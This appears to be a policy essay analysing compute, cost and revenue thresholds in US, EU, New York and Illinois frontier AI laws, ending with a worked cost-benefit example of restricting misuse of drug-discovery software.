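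In RAND's table of attackers, only a top-priority state operation has the budget for a training run at the American threshold. A run at the EU threshold would cost slightly more than the $10 million limit for a standard state operation, and organised criminals could afford several runs at the biological threshold. DeepSeek-V3 would fall below both general thresholds. Its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token), which is a third of the EU threshold.

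Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put the cost of 10^26 operations at $70 million, half the previous estimate. They assume each chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic, but the lower rent explains only a small part of the difference. Their total implies that each chip completes about 7 × 10^14 operations a second, which would be 71% utilisation, compared with 40% in the previous estimate. Like DeepSeek's figure, both estimates leave out staff and experiments.

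The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time. The faster chip is invented.

| Assumptions | Chip-hours | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 operations a second, 40% utilisation, $2 an hour | 69 million | $139 million |
| Rent of $3 an hour | 69 million | $208 million |
| 56% utilisation | 50 million | $99 million |
| Chip 2.5 times as fast, $4 an hour | 28 million | $111 million |
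| The same faster chip after its rent falls to $2 | 28 million | $56 million |
| Original chip, calculating with shorter numbers at twice the speed | 35 million | $69 million |

A new chip lowers the price of an operation only if its speed rises by a larger percentage than its rent. As the last row shows, precision also affects the price. Chips work faster when they store each number with fewer digits, but the American laws count an operation the same way whatever its precision, so two companies could each perform 10^26 operations and pay very different amounts.

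These differences would have mattered under the original RAISE Act, because its $100 million threshold is close to the price of 10^26 operations. A company that raised utilisation from 40% to 56% could have trained the same model for $99 million and avoided the law. To make the calculation uniform, the New York State Senate's text required developers to use average published US cloud computing prices at the start of training. A company that owned its chips therefore couldn't use its own lower costs, which Cottier and colleagues found to be about half the rental price on average. But developers still did the calculation themselves, and the law required only that it be reasonable.

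### Why a dollar line and an operations line drift apart

Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys on chips used in AI doubles every 2.1 years. That is about 1.4x a year, slightly faster than the 1.3x used earlier for DeepSeek's costs. The table starts from the $139 million estimate and applies the 1.4x rate. Its last column also assumes that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability threefold each year, which is the common central estimate.

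| Years from now | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Operations needed for an ability that takes 10^26 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 2.1 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 10^25 |
| 4.2 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 | 10^24 |
| 6.3 | $17 million | 5.8 × 10^26 | 10^23 |

A law that sets only an operations threshold covers companies with smaller budgets each year, because the same number of operations costs less. A dollar threshold alone lets companies train larger and larger models without being covered. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act covered only models that exceeded both thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million. If 10^26 operations cost $139 million, every model above the operations threshold is also above the dollar threshold. After about a year, 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million, and the dollar threshold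 would then determine which models the law covers.

Neither threshold corresponds to a fixed level of ability. On these assumptions, in about two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations by using 10^25, for about $7 million. The new model would be at the EU's threshold and far below the American one. The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain, but even at 2x a year, the computing needed would fall to 10^25 operations within three and a half years.

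The largest developers keep increasing their spending, so the number of models above each threshold grows. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported above 10^26 operations and only one above 10^25. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts a handful above 10^26 now and cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. If testing one model cost $2 million (an invented figure), testing 165 would cost $330 million, and many of them would be well behind the leading models.

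Somebody therefore has to keep adjusting the threshold. Heim and Koessler would lower it as algorithms improve, and raise it if the models it covers prove harmless or if it starts to burden many small developers. The executive order required the Secretary of Commerce to update its thresholds regularly, and the EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 figure. New York and Illinois wrote 10^26 into their statutes, and their regulators can recommend changes in annual reports, which begin in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

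### What a count of training operations leaves out

Developers improve a model after its main training run with little additional computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model with further examples, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the main run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such later work can improve a model as much as multiplying its training computing by 5 to 20 would. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could therefore perform like one trained with at least 10^26 while its computing stayed well below the American threshold.

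New York and Illinois count fine-tuning and other later training toward a model's total computing, and the EU AI Act recommends the same. If later training takes 1% of the computing, counting it affects only models that were already just under the threshold. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, because companies may adapt one model many times and would have to recalculate each time. They suggest that regulators instead set the threshold up to ten times lower to allow for later improvements. That advice is weaker when later training uses a lot of computing, since a developer that used as much for it as for the main run would report only half its total.

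The original RAISE Act had a separate rule for distillation, which covered a copy of a frontier model if the computing for the copy cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A good copy can cost far less. At an assumed 10,000 tokens per example, one pass through the 800,000 examples used to train DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter copy of R1 would take about 1.5 × 10^21 operations and cost around $2,000. The amended law doesn't mention distillation, so it covers a copy only if the copy's own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

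A count of training operations also excludes the computing used to run the model afterward. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists several ways to get better results from a finished model, such as letting it reason for longer or generating many answers and keeping the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that these methods could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. But an older model may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times as much computing without a lot more research.

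Adding this computing to the total would not solve the problem. A model usually needs about two operations per active parameter for each token it processes. One of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, at 100 million tokens, would therefore take about 7 × 10^18 operations with a model like DeepSeek-V3. A thousand such attacks would add less than 10^22, a tiny fraction of any threshold in the table except the biological one. Regulators would have to look at how a particular customer uses the model, and a developer can't know that before training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that the rules might also cover some systems with less training, but it describes the problem as serious for thresholds in general.

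The thresholds also miss small specialised models, such as a drone's guidance model, which falls far below all of them. The executive order tried to address this for biological models by setting a threshold a thousand times lower. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) reports that a protein model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded that threshold sixfold without clearly being more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold, and face only the much higher general one, by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, since the lower one applied only to models trained "primarily" on them.

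Heim and Koessler are unsure that a computing threshold for biological models makes sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the computing that general models do, so many laboratories would exceed any useful threshold, and data quality matters more than the amount of computing. None of the four laws in force or due to take effect sets such a threshold. The New York and Illinois laws cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so they exclude specialised biological models, however much computing those models took to train.

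### Why the state laws use revenue

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the original would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, align the law with California's. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) confirms that a $500 million revenue test replaced the computing-cost tests. The official reasons for the change were therefore clarity and consistency between states, not a finding that revenue predicts danger.

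A revenue threshold has practical advantages. Companies already record their revenue, while the original test required a hypothetical calculation from published cloud prices. Chip prices don't affect the measure. Revenue is also a guide to whether a company can afford to comply. If the full set of duties cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 50% for one with $10 million. Gupta and Reddie criticize computing thresholds on this ground, saying that large firms can absorb the cost of reports, secure facilities and outside evaluators while small laboratories often can't.

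Low revenue doesn't make a developer's model safer. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors, spend $139 million of it on a training run and have almost no sales. It would have to publish basic facts about the model and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an audit. Because the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, a company whose revenue first passes the threshold in February doesn't become "large" until the following January. The laws also count affiliates' revenue, so a rich company can't avoid the rules by putting its model in a subsidiary with no sales.

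If the cost of 10^26 operations falls to $35 million in about four years, many more companies will pass the computing threshold with revenue far below the $500 million threshold. Their exemption will spare them the expense of the stricter duties, but it will also hold even if they publicly release a dangerous model's weights.

The penalties are also small for the companies that do qualify. A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of their revenue. A company that considered only the fine might pay it rather than spend $5 million a year on compliance, although it would also face bad publicity and larger fines for repeated violations.

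### Computing as a first filter

Heim and Koessler write that more computing power tends to reduce a model's errors in predicting text, that fewer errors tend to mean more ability, and that more ability tends to mean more risk. Each of these relationships is imperfect, so they call computing power a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still defend using it because a regulator needs some way to choose which models to examine, and the more accurate measures come too late or cost too much to apply to every model.

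A developer can estimate how much computing a model will need before training it, so it can put security in place before there are any weights to steal. The company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the code or data. Cheating is hard, because a developer who uses less computing with the same methods will usually get a weaker model. A developer can more easily make a model score low on a particular test.

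Regulators and companies should therefore use the threshold to decide which models to examine, and use the results to decide which safeguards are necessary. Heim and Koessler compare this to American environmental rules, under which a certain concentration of a pollutant leads to a fuller study. The EU AI Act mostly works this way. A company can argue that a model above 10^25 operations doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold because of its number of users or other features. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and says that computing thresholds can't replace thresholds for capability or risk.

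There is also an argument for setting the threshold above all existing models, as the executive order did. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) expect more capable models to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen in current ones. If so, the largest new models most need examination, before anyone knows what they can do.

Hooker replies that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 rather than a higher or lower figure. A justification would require predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and researchers are bad at this. They can forecast how well a model will predict text, but performance on actual tasks often improves irregularly. She also argues that size is becoming a worse guide to ability. Aya 23 8B, a small multilingual model, easily outperforms BLOOM, an older model with 22 times as many parameters.

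This comparison is good evidence that a fixed threshold becomes outdated, but weaker evidence against using computing power as a filter. Aya is newer than BLOOM and benefits from better data and methods. Heim and Koessler claim that more computing power produces a better model when the methods are the same, so a regulator comparing models from the same year could still expect the one trained with the most computing power to be among the most capable. They accept some of Hooker's points but think she overlooks how limited a role existing laws give the threshold.

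Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. Each year, regulators would rank that year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5–10%. She points out that the US government already adjusts some consumer-credit limits for inflation every year. Regulators would have a predictable amount of work and would always examine some current models. However, a developer couldn't know before training whether its model would rank high enough to be examined, so it might not know to protect the weights. The percentage also doesn't depend on how dangerous the models are. Regulators would examine 5–10% of a year's models even if none could help someone make a weapon, and if half could, they would miss most of them.

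Gupta and Reddie add a political objection. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published export controls, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Within four months, under a new president, the department announced that it would withdraw them, saying they burdened industry and damaged diplomatic relations. Gupta and Reddie argue that the government could drop the rule so easily because it had never specified the harm the rule was meant to prevent, so nobody had to show that the harm had become less likely. The New York and Illinois laws partly answer this objection by defining catastrophic risk, though neither explains how 10^26 operations relates to 50 deaths or $1 billion.

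### When restricting a capability is warranted

The laws in force or about to take effect mainly require companies to test, report and plan. A stronger rule would limit who can use a capability, or require developers to remove it from the model. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, think such restrictions often hinder legitimate use as well as misuse, because a developer rarely knows what a user will do with an answer. Society usually deals with misuse later, by limiting the damage or punishing the culprit. Anderljung and Hazell think restricting a capability is warranted when those measures are not enough, the possible harm is large, and the restriction would hinder misuse without much effect on legitimate use.

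They combine two ratios to judge the balance. The Value Ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from legitimate use:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm per misuse ÷ average value per use)

The Targetedness Ratio measures how precisely the restriction affects misuse:

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses it catches ÷ share of uses it catches) × (harm it removes from each misuse caught ÷ value it removes from each use caught)

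The harm and value removed in the second formula are percentages. Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented per dollar of benefit lost, and a result above 1 favours the restriction.

Anderljung and Hazell discuss the drug-discovery software that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules. It ran on a 2015 MacBook, so no threshold for computing or revenue would have identified it. They suggest that developers keep such software on their own servers, block highly toxic results, keep records, and give approved researchers fuller access. They say that limiting the damage from a chemical attack is difficult and that police should ideally intervene while the attacker is still planning. They do not quantify the case, so all the figures below are invented.

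Suppose scientists use such software for 20,000 projects a year, worth $50,000 each, or $1 billion in total. Two people a year try to misuse it, and each attempt causes $50 million of expected harm. The Value Ratio is 0.1, so the software does ten times as much good as harm and a complete ban would be a mistake. The proposed filter catches 80% of misuses and 2% of legitimate projects. It removes half the expected harm from each misuse it catches, because some attackers find other software, and the delay costs each affected project 10% of its value. The Targetedness Ratio is

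(80% ÷ 2%) × (50% ÷ 10%) = 200

The product is 20. The filter prevents $40 million of harm a year and costs researchers $2 million in lost benefits.

These ratios leave out the cost of running the restriction. If 20 companies each spend $1 million a year on servers, records and staff to review applications, the total cost rises from $2 million to $22 million. The filter would then prevent $1.82 of harm for each dollar it costs, so it is still worth having, but by a much smaller margin.

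The result also depends on what else attackers can use. The researchers built their software from public data and programs, and a capable attacker could do the same. If the filter removed only 10% of the harm from each misuse it caught, it would prevent $8 million of harm at a total cost of $22 million. It would still pass by Anderljung and Hazell's ratios alone, because $8 million of prevented harm against $2 million of lost benefits is 4 to 1, but including compliance costs would reverse the decision.

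They think that other controls probably matter more in this case, such as requiring custom chemical manufacturers to check what their customers ask for, which works whichever software the attacker used. Suppose these checks are already in place and remove 60% of the harm, leaving $40 million a year. The filter would then prevent only $16 million of harm and cost $22 million, so it would no longer be worth the money. If each misuse would do ten times as much damage, the filter would prevent $160 million of harm and be well worth its cost. A regulator deciding on the filter would therefore need to find out how much harm the manufacturers' checks already prevent.
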